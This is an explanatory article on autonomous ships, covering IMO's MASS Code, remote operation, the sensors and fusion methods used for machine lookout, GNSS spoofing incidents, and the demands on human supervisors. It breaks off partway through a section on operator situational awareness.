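# Sensing, autonomous navigation and remote operation on autonomous ships, and what they demand of human operators

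## What an autonomous ship is and what human control of it means

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for merchant shipping. It is broad enough to cover both a container ship with a crew aboard and its chief engineer in an office ashore, and a survey vessel with nobody aboard. These ships depend on three technologies: sensors and software that build a picture of the surroundings, software that chooses and steers a course, and a data link to a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions.

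Every autonomous ship still has a human master who is responsible for it, and people on board or ashore monitor its systems and must step in when the systems cannot handle a situation. Their work is easiest to understand by comparing it with the work it replaces.

### The watch on a conventional bridge

On a conventional merchant ship, the deck officers take turns running the bridge, commonly for four hours at a time. The officer of the watch represents the master, keeps the ship on the planned route, checks its position, monitors traffic and manoeuvres as required by COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. After dark, a lookout normally joins the officer. Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, the officer may not give the lookout any duty that would interfere with keeping a lookout.

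Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so as to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Suppose the officer of a motor ship sees a red light off the starboard bow. Ships carry red on their port side, so the other vessel is probably crossing from right to left. The officer takes its compass bearing, waits, and takes it again. If the bearing hardly changes while the distance shrinks, the officer has to assume a risk of collision, and because the other motor ship is to starboard, the officer's own ship must give way. The officer turns early, and far enough for the people on the other bridge to notice, then keeps watching until that ship is past and clear.

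The master need not be on the bridge for any of this. The officer calls the master when visibility drops, when traffic causes concern or when in doubt. The master is responsible for the outcome either way, and also for the crew, the cargo, the condition of the ship, the response to a fire and the rescue of people in distress nearby.

Much of the rulebook assumes that these people are present. From 2018 to 2022, IMO reviewed its treaties to see how they would apply to ships with varying degrees of automation. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists rules on manual operation, bridge alarms and watchkeeping among the difficulties.

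### What the three technologies take over

Sensing systems take over the first part of the lookout's work. Radar, cameras and AIS receivers (which pick up ships' radio broadcasts of their identity, position, course and speed) collect data, and software detects objects, classifies them and plots them on a screen. An autonomous navigation system carries out the rest of the sequence in the crossing example by calculating the risk, selecting a manoeuvre and steering. IMO defines such a system as able to navigate without human intervention "under specified conditions". Outside those conditions, a person has to take over or the ship has to enter a fallback state, such as holding position.

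The link ashore lets a person do the ship's tasks from land, but that person loses the view from the window, the fog signal, the motion of the deck and the smell of smoke, except where sensors detect them and the link transmits the data. In *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues describe the link as a combination of systems, mainly satellite far from land, with VHF radio, AIS or 5G networks as possible supplements near the coast. They reviewed 81 publications and found that seafarers are changing from onboard operators and decision-makers into remote supervisors and partners of the software.

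### From degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

Before IMO could test its treaties against such ships it needed a way to sort them, and in 2018 it settled on four degrees of autonomy. In the summary given in West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a marine insurer's guide, they are:

- Degree 1: a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control.
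- Degree 2: a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
- Degree 3: a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
- Degree 4: a fully autonomous ship, on which the systems make decisions and take actions independently.

IMO noted at the time that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship might operate at several of them during one voyage. Many people still read them as a ranking. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, call them levels that run from human-operated ships up to fully autonomous navigation.

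The scheme mixes how much the software does with where the people are. Degrees 2 and 3 differ only in whether seafarers are aboard, and degree 4 does not specify where they are. Each degree also applies to a whole ship, although an owner may well automate the lookout, move the engine watch ashore and leave the mooring lines to a crew. In 2021 IMO still expected a code suitable for all four degrees. By June 2023 its safety committee had agreed on "modes of operation" as a working term, according to a history by IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey them.

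IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026. It covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main convention on safety of life at sea, and their remote operations centres. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft, and IMO invites governments to apply it to vessels of less than 500 gross tonnage. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code that governments can try out. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The Code sets goals and leaves the technical solution to the designer. Its general goal is the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship.

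Shipping Australia (2026) notes that the Code has moved on from the four degrees. A mode of operation is the condition under which a ship's functions run, whether autonomously or remotely, and with or without people on board. Each mode's description must identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software "agents" perform them, which agents supervise, where these agents are, and what other systems and people take part. The mode may change from one phase of a voyage to the next. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* argues that autonomy will arrive function by function and system by system, so the rules have to work at that level too.

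Designers can divide even a single function between people and systems. IMO breaks control down into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and ABS, the American classification society, grades functions by the same four stages. In what ABS calls a smart function, systems monitor and analyse while people decide and act. A semi-autonomous function depends on a person for the decision or the action. ABS calls a function autonomous only when systems perform all four stages, and it cautions against equating that with an unmanned ship.

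### The ships in service

Three small Norwegian cargo ships show why the finer description is useful. One of them, the *Yara Birkeland*, is a battery-powered container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, a trip that gCaptain puts at about seven nautical miles. Its backers announced it in 2017, planning remote operation for 2019 and full autonomy for 2020, according to gCaptain's *World's First Zero-Emission, Fully Autonomous Ship Planned for 2020*. The ship entered commercial service in 2022 with people aboard. The journalist Tina Aasen, writing for the technology group Kongsberg, later reported that the crew had shrunk from five to three and that the partners were aiming for crewless sailing in 2025, but there was still a crew on the bridge when that year ended.

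The *Marit* and the *Therese* carry truck trailers across the Oslofjord for the grocery distributor ASKO. Kongsberg (2020) expected approval for fully unmanned operation during 2024. The two vessels entered service in 2022 with four people aboard each, for a planned two-year certification period, according to The Maritime Executive's *Electric Autonomous Ro-Ro Freight Ferries Begin Service in Norway*. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer* reports that in mid-2026 the *Marit* still had two people aboard, who can take control if necessary, while its operators waited for final approval. SINTEF is a Norwegian research institute that coordinated the technical side of a recent demonstration in the fjord.

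The engineer's job has moved ashore on all three ships. The company Massterly got approval in July 2025 to do the engineer's work for one ship from its operations centre, moved to two ships per operator in October and began a three-ship trial in February 2026, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. By that summer, a single chief engineer ashore was overseeing all three. The partners next want permission to move the navigator's job ashore, and then the captain's. In the old scheme, these ships' bridges would roughly fit degree 1 and their engine rooms degree 2.

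*Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that inspects pipelines and seabed with nobody aboard, has gone further with a narrower job. Norwegian authorities allowed it to work without a support vessel in October 2025 (Reach Subsea, *Reach Remote 1*, 2025), and Reach Subsea (2026) reported full flag-state approval for commercial work in European waters the following February. British acceptance followed. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes the vessel as "fully autonomous". The company's description, which matches SINTEF's, is a better guide to who does the work. It says the vessel operates "entirely through remote operations", which means a person is at the controls.

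Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, sees the near-term market for autonomous vessels in small craft that survey seabeds, inspect cables and monitor wind farms, and calls the crewless ocean-going cargo ship a longer-term challenge.

For large ships, the crewless bridge is still at the study stage. In June 2026 the Korean owner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its sister company Avikus and ABS agreed to study how the crew of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier might leave the bridge during deep-sea passages. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the crew would leave only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open ocean, and that the study is to produce a technical publication. Avikus, which sells the navigation system, expects a conditionally unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach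 the market under the Code.

### Why owners want them, and what happens to human error

The case for autonomous ships is partly about money and people. SINTEF estimates that replacing a large offshore ship with *Reach Remote 1* cuts emissions by 90 per cent and the crew requirement by 75 per cent. Work ashore also fits better with family life and opens the profession to people who could not work on board, including wheelchair users. SINTEF also cites a shortage of some 89,000 officers by 2026, a forecast that the industry bodies BIMCO and ICS made in 2021. SINTEF is a partner in developing these ships, so it has an interest in the case for them. It acknowledges, however, that remote control alone will not bring the same benefits to cargo ships, because they have to stay big enough for their cargo. To get those benefits, one crew has to oversee several ships, so the economic argument for autonomous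 cargo ships depends on dividing an operator's attention.

The other argument for autonomy is safety. Xiang and colleagues report the common view that autonomy can reduce human error, which people in the industry have long regarded as a leading cause of accidents. This view has some merit, since software does not fall asleep on watch. But accident files record crews' mistakes and rarely include the engine alarm that someone dealt with or the bad turn by another ship that an officer anticipated. Counting errors therefore gives a poor estimate of what would happen without the crew.

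Krzysztof Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala tried a more direct estimate in 2017. They took 100 accident reports and assessed whether each accident would have been more likely, and its consequences worse, if the ship had been unmanned. They judged that collisions and groundings would be less likely, but that the consequences of other accidents, particularly fires, could be much worse because nobody would be aboard to fight them. These are judgements about ships that did not exist, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

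Taking people off the bridge does not take them out of the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial process control in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him can make mistakes that become a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. On a ship, an officer's misjudgement of a crossing vessel might be replaced by a programmer's oversight about crossing vessels and a supervisor's failure to catch it. The programmer's oversight would be present on every ship with that software.

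### Supervising, and staying in the loop

The supervisor's job, called supervisory control, is to watch an automated system do the work and step in when needed. Bainbridge's second irony concerns this job. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and she cited wartime vigilance research that found attention slipping within about half an hour. Skills also fade when people do not use them, yet the supervisor takes over when something unusual is happening, and then needs more skill than someone who had been steering all along.

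The supervisor has to maintain situational awareness. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, divided it into three levels in work from the late 1980s and the 1990s. The first is perceiving what is around, such as a red light to starboard. The second is understanding what it means, for example that a ship is crossing on a steady bearing and we have to give way. The third is projecting what will happen next, for example that a turn to starboard now will take us safely astern of the other ship but close to a buoy in six minutes. IMO's definition in the Code follows hers closely and adds the condition of the ship's own systems, so a remote supervisor must keep track of both the sea and the automation.

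A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing and why. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system gave varying amounts of help and then failed. Participants who had left more of the decision-making to the system took longer to decide for themselves when it failed. They also understood the facts less well, although their perception of them had not declined. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving answers. The experiment involved no ships, but it suggests that displaying information clearly may not be enough to ensure that a supervisor understands it.

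Against this background the Code's provision on human oversight reads as a fairly demanding test. Everyone responsible for managing a MASS, on board or ashore, should have three abilities:

1. to understand and interpret what the system puts out;
2. to supervise the system and, as appropriate, verify the decisions it initiates;
3. to intervene or override if required.

An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose the software has classified a crossing ship as a buoy and is holding course. An operator with a working override button has the third ability, and may also understand from a clear display that the software has plotted a buoy. But without a camera image or radar track to check this against, the operator lacks the second ability and has no reason to press the button. An operator with good cameras can see the mistake, but still lacks the third ability if the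 command reaches the ship too late to prevent a collision.

IMO addresses that last difficulty in general terms. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions, and they should get "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility. The provision doesn't specify a time in seconds or minutes. Polaris and its partners plan to derive their own figure from the ore carrier's operating data, and The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* lists crew response times among the factors that will determine when someone has to be on the bridge.

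## How the ship senses its surroundings

The officer in the crossing example needed a red light, a compass and a few minutes of watching to recognise a risk of collision. On an autonomous ship, sensors and software have to reach the same conclusion in five steps:

1. Detection: the software picks out an echo, a patch of an image or a radio message that probably comes from a real object.
2. Classification: it assigns the object to a category, such as ferry, buoy or kayak.
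3. Tracking: it links detections from successive moments into one moving object and estimates its course and speed.
4. Matching: it works out which radar echo, camera image and AIS report belong to the same ship and merges them. Engineers call the merging sensor fusion.
5. Prediction: it projects each object's movement, including the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed.

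The software can classify and track only the objects that sensors detect. If no sensor detects a kayak, the screen shows open water where the kayak is.

### What each sensor measures

No single sensor replaces an officer's eyes and ears, so ships carry several. The distances here are rough working figures for a merchant ship.

| Sensor | What it measures | Useful range | What blinds or misleads it |
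|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and bearing of objects that reflect radio waves | 20 nautical miles or more for a large ship, a few for a small boat | Echoes from waves, rain, other radars, land in the way |
| AIS receiver | Nothing directly; it receives the identity, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast | About 20 nautical miles or more | Transmitters that are absent, off or wrong; radio interference |
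| Daylight camera | Colour image and precise bearing | A few nautical miles for a ship, a few hundred metres for a swimmer | Darkness, fog, rain, snow, glare |
| Thermal infrared camera | Heat image and bearing | Similar, with less detail | Heavy rain, warm backgrounds |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, from reflected laser pulses | 100 to 200 metres | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections off the water |
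| Microphones | Sound signals and their rough direction | Half a mile to 2 nautical miles | Wind, the ship's own engines, ships that stay silent |
| Satellite positioning | The ship's own position and speed | Worldwide | Jamming, false signals, receiver faults |

A radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. An echo from 2 nautical miles away returns after about 25 millionths of a second, which gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The beam is about a degree wide, so radar measures distance much better than bearing. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of radar that ships carry. X-band radar, at 8 to 12 gigahertz, resolves 1 to 15 metres in distance and 0.5 to 1 degree in bearing. S-band radar, at 2 to 4 gigahertz, resolves 10 to 30 metres and 1 to 2.3 degrees,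 but its longer waves get through rain better.

The Earth's curvature limits the range of both kinds. With heights in metres, the line of sight for radio waves is roughly 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height) kilometres. An antenna 25 metres up therefore has a line of sight to the top of a 1-metre-high boat out to about 25 kilometres, or 13 nautical miles. In practice, the echo from a small fibreglass boat becomes indistinguishable from the background at a much shorter range.

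Cameras give a much finer bearing, but their range depends on how many pixels an object fills. In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a shipboard system whose camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, covering about 63 degrees. At 2 nautical miles, one pixel near the middle of the image covers about 2.4 metres, so a 10-metre boat is about four pixels wide.

Fog reduces the camera's range further by mixing its own grey into the light from the object. In the standard model in Liu and colleagues' review, each point in the image has the brightness f × t + A × (1 − t), where f is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. When t falls to 0.1, a ship has a tenth of the contrast it has in clear air. Researchers also use this formula to add fog to clear pictures when they train detection software. The review lists benchmarks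 for restricted visibility among the field's open problems, so a good score in clear weather is weak evidence of how well the software will work on a foggy night.

Sun glare off the water overloads a camera's pixels, and no processing can recover the lost detail. Thermal cameras work in the dark, but a typical one has only 640 by 512 pixels. Lidar measures distance to a precision of about 2 centimetres, which makes it useful for docking. Its short range makes it of little use for avoiding collisions at sea, because a ship at 10 knots covers 200 metres in under 40 seconds.

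Microphones matter because COLREG requires a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, and because ships in fog must sound signals. Under the rules, the whistle of a ship of 200 metres or more should carry about 2 nautical miles, and that of a boat under 20 metres about half a mile. A system with several microphones can estimate where a sound comes from using small differences in when it reaches each one. But microphones pick up only ships that make a sound. The crew of the ferry *Marco Polo*, which ran aground off southern Sweden in October 2023, never used the foghorn as the fog thickened, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025).

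Much of the ship's picture of its surroundings depends on satellite positioning, even though satellite positioning doesn't detect other ships. Radar and cameras measure where an object is relative to the ship, so the software needs the ship's own position and heading to put that object on a chart. AIS also depends on other ships' satellite positioning, since each ship broadcasts the position its own receiver has calculated.

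### Small boats and objects the software has not learned

Detection always involves a threshold. Radar software typically compares each echo with the level around it and keeps those that exceed that level by enough. In a rough sea, the waves near the ship return so many echoes, known as sea clutter, that a small boat may no longer stand out. Lowering the threshold brings the boat back but also adds false targets, which take up an operator's attention.

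Small boats are hard to detect with nearly all of the ship's sensors. The IMO requires AIS on passenger ships and on ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, so most pleasure boats and many fishing boats don't have to carry it. Wooden and fibreglass hulls reflect radar weakly. The ship then has to rely on its camera, where a boat may occupy only four pixels, and on a rainy night it may have no sensor that detects the boat reliably.

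Camera software usually relies on a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures to draw a box around each object and name it. Its accuracy depends heavily on which pictures it learned from. In the NavEYE tests, Liu and colleagues' detector scored 58.4 per cent when trained only on a general collection of everyday photographs, and 91.0 per cent after further training on ship images. The score is average precision, which rises when the detector finds ships and falls when it draws false boxes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half of their combined area. Using larger images raised the score to 94.0 per cent, which the researchers attribute to better detail on small and distant ships. Averaged over stricter overlap requirements, the score was 63.0 per cent, so the software found most ships but often drew the boxes imprecisely.

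They recorded the test images with a daylight camera on a voyage near Zhoushan, China, and grouped the results by traffic density, but not by rain, glare or darkness. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies to ships like those in the images, in the conditions of that voyage.

A detector of this kind can only assign objects to categories it has learned. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, point out that these categories often leave out rare hazards such as a fire or a diver's flag. The detector may label the blue and white flag that warns of divers as a buoy, or miss it entirely. Even if it drew a correct box around the flag, the navigation software would still lack the information that people may be underwater nearby.

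### Vision-language models as lookouts

Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text, could interpret such scenes. They used 40 harbour images, ten each of fires, diver flags, people overboard and written signs. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with half the weight on recognising the hazard and a quarter each on explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible response. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds and scored 0.83, and the difference in score was well within the margin of error. A ship at 10 knots travels about 30 metres in 5.7 seconds and 300 metres in 59 seconds.

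The models did well on fires and signs but worse on diver flags and people overboard, a difference the averages hide. Of the answers about diver flags, 64 per cent fell into the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30 per cent for people overboard and 1.4 per cent for fires. The models struggled with small, faint objects, as conventional detectors do. Some of the poor answers sounded reasonable because they recommended slowing down or keeping clear, even though the model had missed the hazard.

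Christensen and colleagues used another GPT-5 model to grade the answers against descriptions written by people. OpenAI's models scored highest, but the grader was also an OpenAI model, although it was not told which company's model had produced each answer. Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. The best model chose a path that human raters found acceptable in 68 per cent of scenes, compared with 45 per cent for holding position.

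The researchers also ran the system five times on a real vessel near a diver flag, with an operator ashore who could take over. The whole sequence worked, but the model took around 30 seconds, and a person raised the initial alert by hand. The trial therefore tested whether the model could interpret a scene after an alert, but not whether it could notice a problem unprompted, as a lookout must. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones on the same images, but 40 scenes are too few to establish how often any model would miss a swimmer.

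### Why two sensors beat one

Suppose a radar and a camera both detect a ship 2 nautical miles, or 3,704 metres, away. The uncertainty in the ship's sideways position is the distance multiplied by the bearing error in radians. If the radar has a bearing error of 1 degree, the uncertainty is 3,704 × 0.01745, or about 65 metres. If the camera has an error of 0.1 degree, it is about 6.5 metres.

For distance, though, radar is more accurate than a single camera. The radar might be accurate to within 30 metres. The camera estimates distance from the angle between the horizon and the ship's waterline. The NavEYE camera is 12.5 metres up, and from that height the angle is only 0.19 degrees, so an error of 0.1 degrees could produce an estimate anywhere from 2.4 to 7.7 kilometres.

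Inverse-variance weighting combines the two. The variance is the square of the uncertainty σ, and each measurement gets a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance:

combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The radar's sideways uncertainty is ten times the camera's, so its variance is 100 times as large. The camera therefore gets 100/101 of the weight, about 99 per cent, and the combined sideways uncertainty is about 6.4 metres. For distance, the radar gets almost all the weight and the uncertainty stays at about 30 metres. The radar alone placed the ship within 65 metres sideways and 30 metres in distance, and the camera alone placed it within 6.5 metres sideways and a couple of kilometres in distance. Nearly all the gain comes from each sensor covering the direction in which the other is weak, since averaging takes only a few centimetres off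 the camera's sideways uncertainty.

This sideways error matters because the risk of collision depends on whether the other ship's bearing is changing. If two position fixes taken a minute apart each have 65 metres of sideways error, the estimate of the other ship's sideways speed is uncertain by about 1.5 metres per second, or 3 knots. If the ships are due to meet in six minutes, the predicted passing distance is uncertain by about 550 metres, compared with about 55 metres using the camera's bearing. Real systems reduce the uncertainty from either sensor by averaging over many fixes, but the camera's finer bearing is still an advantage.

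The calculation assumes that the errors are random and independent, that the software has the right figures for their size, and that both measurements are of the same ship. If the camera is mounted half a degree off, it places the ship 32 metres to one side, but the formula still gives the camera 99 per cent of the weight, and the system reports an uncertainty of 6.4 metres around the wrong position.

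### Following a ship from moment to moment

A Kalman filter applies the same weighting over time. It works in a two-step cycle, combining a prediction with a new measurement rather than readings from two sensors.

In the predict step, the filter moves the ship forward at its estimated speed and course: new position = old position + speed × time. It also increases the uncertainty, because the ship may have turned or slowed down in the meantime. In the update step, it compares the prediction with the new measurement and moves part of the way towards it. For a single dimension, with P as the variance of the prediction and R as the variance of the measurement:

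K = P ÷ (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

If the prediction is uncertain by 30 metres and the measurement by 40, K is 900 ÷ (900 + 1,600) = 0.36. If the measurement lies 50 metres ahead of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate 18 metres forward, and the uncertainty falls to 24 metres, less than for either input. A full filter does this for position and velocity together. When a wave hides the echo, the filter runs only the predict step, and the uncertainty grows until the echo returns or the software drops the track.

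Many filters assume that a ship holds its speed and course between measurements. This is usually reasonable because ships are heavy, but the estimate lags when a ship turns. The lag matters because someone supervising a crossing needs to know when the other vessel turns.

### Matching, and how well it worked on a real voyage

Before merging sensor data, the software has to decide which measurements come from the same ship. The method in *NavEYE* compares each AIS report with each radar track in latitude, longitude, speed and course. It divides each difference by its expected error, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. It discards pairs that score above 3 and then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. The expected errors are 0.005 degrees for latitude (about 560 metres) and for longitude, 3 knots for speed and 3 degrees for course. If a report and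 a track agree in longitude but differ by these amounts in latitude, speed and course, the pair scores √3, or about 1.7, and remains a candidate. In a busy channel, several ships may match the same report this closely.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 135 minutes of recordings from open water, narrow channels and anchorages around Zhoushan. The software found 80 per cent of the true pairs, in which an AIS signal and a radar echo came from the same ship, and 83 per cent of its matches were correct. The rest, about one in six, joined a ship's name to another ship's echo. Two older statistical methods found a similar share of the true pairs, but only 58 and 41 per cent of their matches were correct.

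The software then had to match these tracks to the boxes in the camera image. It matched 97 per cent of them correctly in open water, 80 per cent in ports and anchorages, and 75 per cent in narrow channels. Matching by bearing alone was correct for 32 per cent overall, because ships often line up behind one another. Most of the improvement came from also estimating each ship's distance from the height of its waterline in the image.

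For accuracy of position they had a reference, a GPS logger aboard a 62-metre ferry. Measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, the results were:

| Method | Position error |
|---|---|
| Radar alone | 215 m |
| AIS alone | 87 m |
| Radar and AIS with fixed weights | 100 m |
| Kalman filter | 78 m |
| Weights that change with distance | 70 m |

Fusing radar and AIS data with fixed weights gave worse results than AIS alone, because the less accurate sensor distorted the estimate. The researchers attribute their best result to reducing radar's weight as distance grows. But with their published constants, AIS would get more than 99.9 per cent of the weight at every distance, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the weights.

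Two other features of the trial give reason to expect lower figures elsewhere. The radar's plotting aid ran in manual mode, in which a person normally picks the echoes to follow, so the trial did not test whether software can find a small boat in clutter. The researchers also used different settings for each type of water when matching tracks to the camera image, and a ship passing from open water into a channel would need to change them correctly on its own.

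They also simulated two failures, the loss of AIS data and the loss of radar data. When the software switched straight to the remaining source, the plotted ship jumped 210 metres if AIS was lost and 62 metres if radar was lost. Blending in a projection of the earlier track, which faded out over time, cut the jump to about 23 metres in both cases. The average error during the gap fell from 144 to 38 metres without AIS and from 33 to 6 metres without radar. The smoother track is more accurate, but the jump might have alerted an observer that one source had gone, so the display has to show the loss in some other way.

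### Jamming and spoofing

Signals from positioning satellites are very weak when they reach a ship, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin. Jamming drowns them in noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger counterfeit signals, so the receiver keeps working but calculates a false position. The ship's AIS transmitter then broadcasts this position to everyone nearby. Some crews also falsify their AIS data or switch the transmitter off, though the ship's receiver may be working perfectly.

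Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured how common large-scale spoofing is. They took AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 and used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's position. They flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They then looked for places where many unrelated ships showed the same fault at once, and found 31 persistent zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, including parts of the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. The filter flagged 2,663 vessels for sustained anomalies, typically lasting about 40 minutes. Some of those vessels will have had faulty transmitters, but the study probably underestimates the extent of spoofing, since it ignored displacements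 under 5 kilometres and episodes under half an hour.

The best-known recent case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground on Eliza Shoals near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. The day before, ships in the Red Sea had told the British naval reporting service UKMTO about several hours of interference, according to gCaptain. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes how the ship's AIS position jumped around before the grounding and at one point appeared some 80 kilometres inland. The tracking companies Pole Star Global and Windward both attributed the accident to interference, as did Raymaker and colleagues, who also found the same pattern of false tracks at that location in January 2025. It took more than five weeks to free the ship.

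This is good evidence that the ship received false signals, but weaker evidence about what happened on the bridge, because AIS data do not show which instruments the crew were steering by. MSC had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause when the trade magazine Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. (GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning systems such as GPS.) The collision of the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* a month later shows how hard it can be to tell whether interference caused an accident. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports heavy interference in the area, but also that the *Front Eagle*'s owner and a naval information centre both blamed navigational error.

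Interference also occurs far from any war zone. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January 2026 when it involved seven ships approaching Long Beach.

False satellite data can corrupt the electronic chart, AIS, radar and autopilot at the same time (GeoGarage, 2026). The radar echoes themselves and camera bearings remain correct because radar and cameras measure outward from the ship. A radar can therefore still show that another vessel is 2 miles off the bow while the chart shows both vessels in the wrong place. This makes running aground a more direct danger than collision, unless the collision-avoidance software relies on AIS.

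### Failures that look normal

Software can catch crude failures by itself. A dead camera sends no picture, and a jammed receiver reports that it has no position. Position jumps in early 2025 averaged 6,300 kilometres, according to Windward figures cited by gCaptain, and any speed check would reject them. Comparing independent sensors catches more failures. For example, if the ship's position is false, the radar outline of the coast no longer fits the chart, and the depth under the keel may disagree with the charted depth.

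Errors that stay within the software's tolerances are more dangerous. A false position that drifts by 1 metre per second never differs much from the filter's latest prediction and looks just like a 2-knot current, but after half an hour it is 1.8 kilometres out. Other ships' AIS reports can also be wrong within tolerance. With the settings in *NavEYE*, a report 1.6 kilometres north of the matching radar echo would still pass if the speed and course agreed. Because the software gives AIS nearly all the weight, the merged symbol would then appear at the false position.

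A small boat that no sensor has detected is worse still, because there is no disagreement for the software to find. The same is true of a flag that the detector has labelled a buoy with high confidence, unless another system examines the image independently.

A failure can also set off alarms at first and then leave the screen looking normal. On the ferry *Marco Polo*, a GPS receiver developed a fault at two in the morning that was not caused by an attack. Alarms sounded repeatedly for about ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged them. The electronic chart then switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a ship's position from its last known position using course and speed. The calculation used a drift of 2 degrees to starboard, but the ferry was drifting 2 to 3 degrees to port. This difference of 4 to 5 degrees adds 130 to 160 metres of sideways error for every nautical mile sailed.

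Three hours later the ferry was in the sound west of the island of Hanö, but the chart showed it on its planned route to the east. The ferry hit a shoal at 17 knots. After a second grounding, the chart still showed it drifting in water 30 metres deep. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority blamed the crew's reliance on one method of navigation and inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS.

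Correct information was available the whole time. The radar image was unaffected, a second GPS receiver on the bridge was working, and the rescue centre ashore could see the ferry's real track on AIS. Software that compared the chart position with the second receiver's position would have shown a gap of more than a kilometre within half an hour of the ferry's last turn north, well over an hour before it reached the shoal.

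## How machine lookout changes what the operator notices

The officers of the *Marco Polo* had a correct radar image and a working second GPS receiver on the bridge, yet they kept steering by the chart. When software keeps the lookout, knowing when to doubt what it shows becomes a large part of the operator's job.

An officer on a conventional bridge searches for objects, while an operator supervising a machine lookout starts from a screen on which the software has already drawn and labelled them and given each a course and speed. The operator has to judge whether each symbol has the right position and label, and whether the software has missed anything. Missed objects are much harder to check for, because the operator can point a camera at a symbol but has to search water that the screen shows as empty from scratch, which is the work the software was supposed to take over.

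*Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) defines situational awareness as something that either a seafarer or an autonomous system can have. On that definition, the software and the operator each have a picture of the same sea. A difference between the two gives the operator a chance to spot a mistake, and an operator who simply copies the software's picture loses that chance.

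### The three levels with a machine in between

The machine adds a great deal at the first level, perception. It covers every direction at once, doesn't get tired, and picks up AIS broadcasts from ships below the horizon. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that linked 71 per cent of the human errors in accident reports to problems with situational awareness, most often at this level. That figure is probably too high, because investigators know afterwards which ship the crew should have seen, but it suggests that help with perception is worth having.

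But the operator misses anything the sensors don't detect or the software discards, such as a faint light below the detection threshold. Lynch (2025) points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that an operator ashore also lacks the physical cues of being aboard and so depends more on the technology.

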